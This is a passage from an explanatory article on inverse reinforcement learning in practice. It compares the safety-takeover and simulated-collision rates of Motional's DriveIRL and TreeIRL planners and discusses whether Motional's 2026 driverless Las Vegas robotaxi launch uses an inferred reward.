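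Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as nearly two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL. That fits one type of failure, takeovers to avoid hitting the car ahead. DriveIRL needed one every 2.57 miles, and TreeIRL needed none. For all safety takeovers, TreeIRL was 12.5 times better. The gap was much smaller in detailed simulations of 717 difficult scenes, where front collisions occurred in about 5% of runs for DriveIRL and 3% for TreeIRL. Part of the difference comes from the safety drivers, who took over whenever the car's behaviour seemed unsafe. When the engineers replayed those moments in simulation, they found that many would not have ended in a collision. Takeovers therefore measure whether an experienced driver trusts the car, which matters to passengers but differs from the number of crashes.

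### Both systems in 2026

It is unclear whether Google Maps still uses the reward from the 2023 study. In a survey dated August 2026, Rawat and Rust call that study the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning that they know of. TreeIRL is newer, but its road test covered a few hundred miles on predefined lanes with a safety driver on board.

Motional now carries passengers without a safety driver. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the company ran a pilot service with safety operators from 2022 and logged more than a million miles of test driving. Driverless rides through Uber began on 2 December 2026. CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*, which includes a Reuters interview with Motional's chief executive, puts the initial fleet at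 fewer than a dozen cars. BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas* puts it at about 24.

None of these reports identifies the software that plans the cars' movements. BOL News writes that Motional paused its earlier rollout to redesign its technology around large AI models, so DriveIRL and TreeIRL may not be used in the current service. The launch is therefore not evidence that a car can drive unsupervised using an inferred reward.
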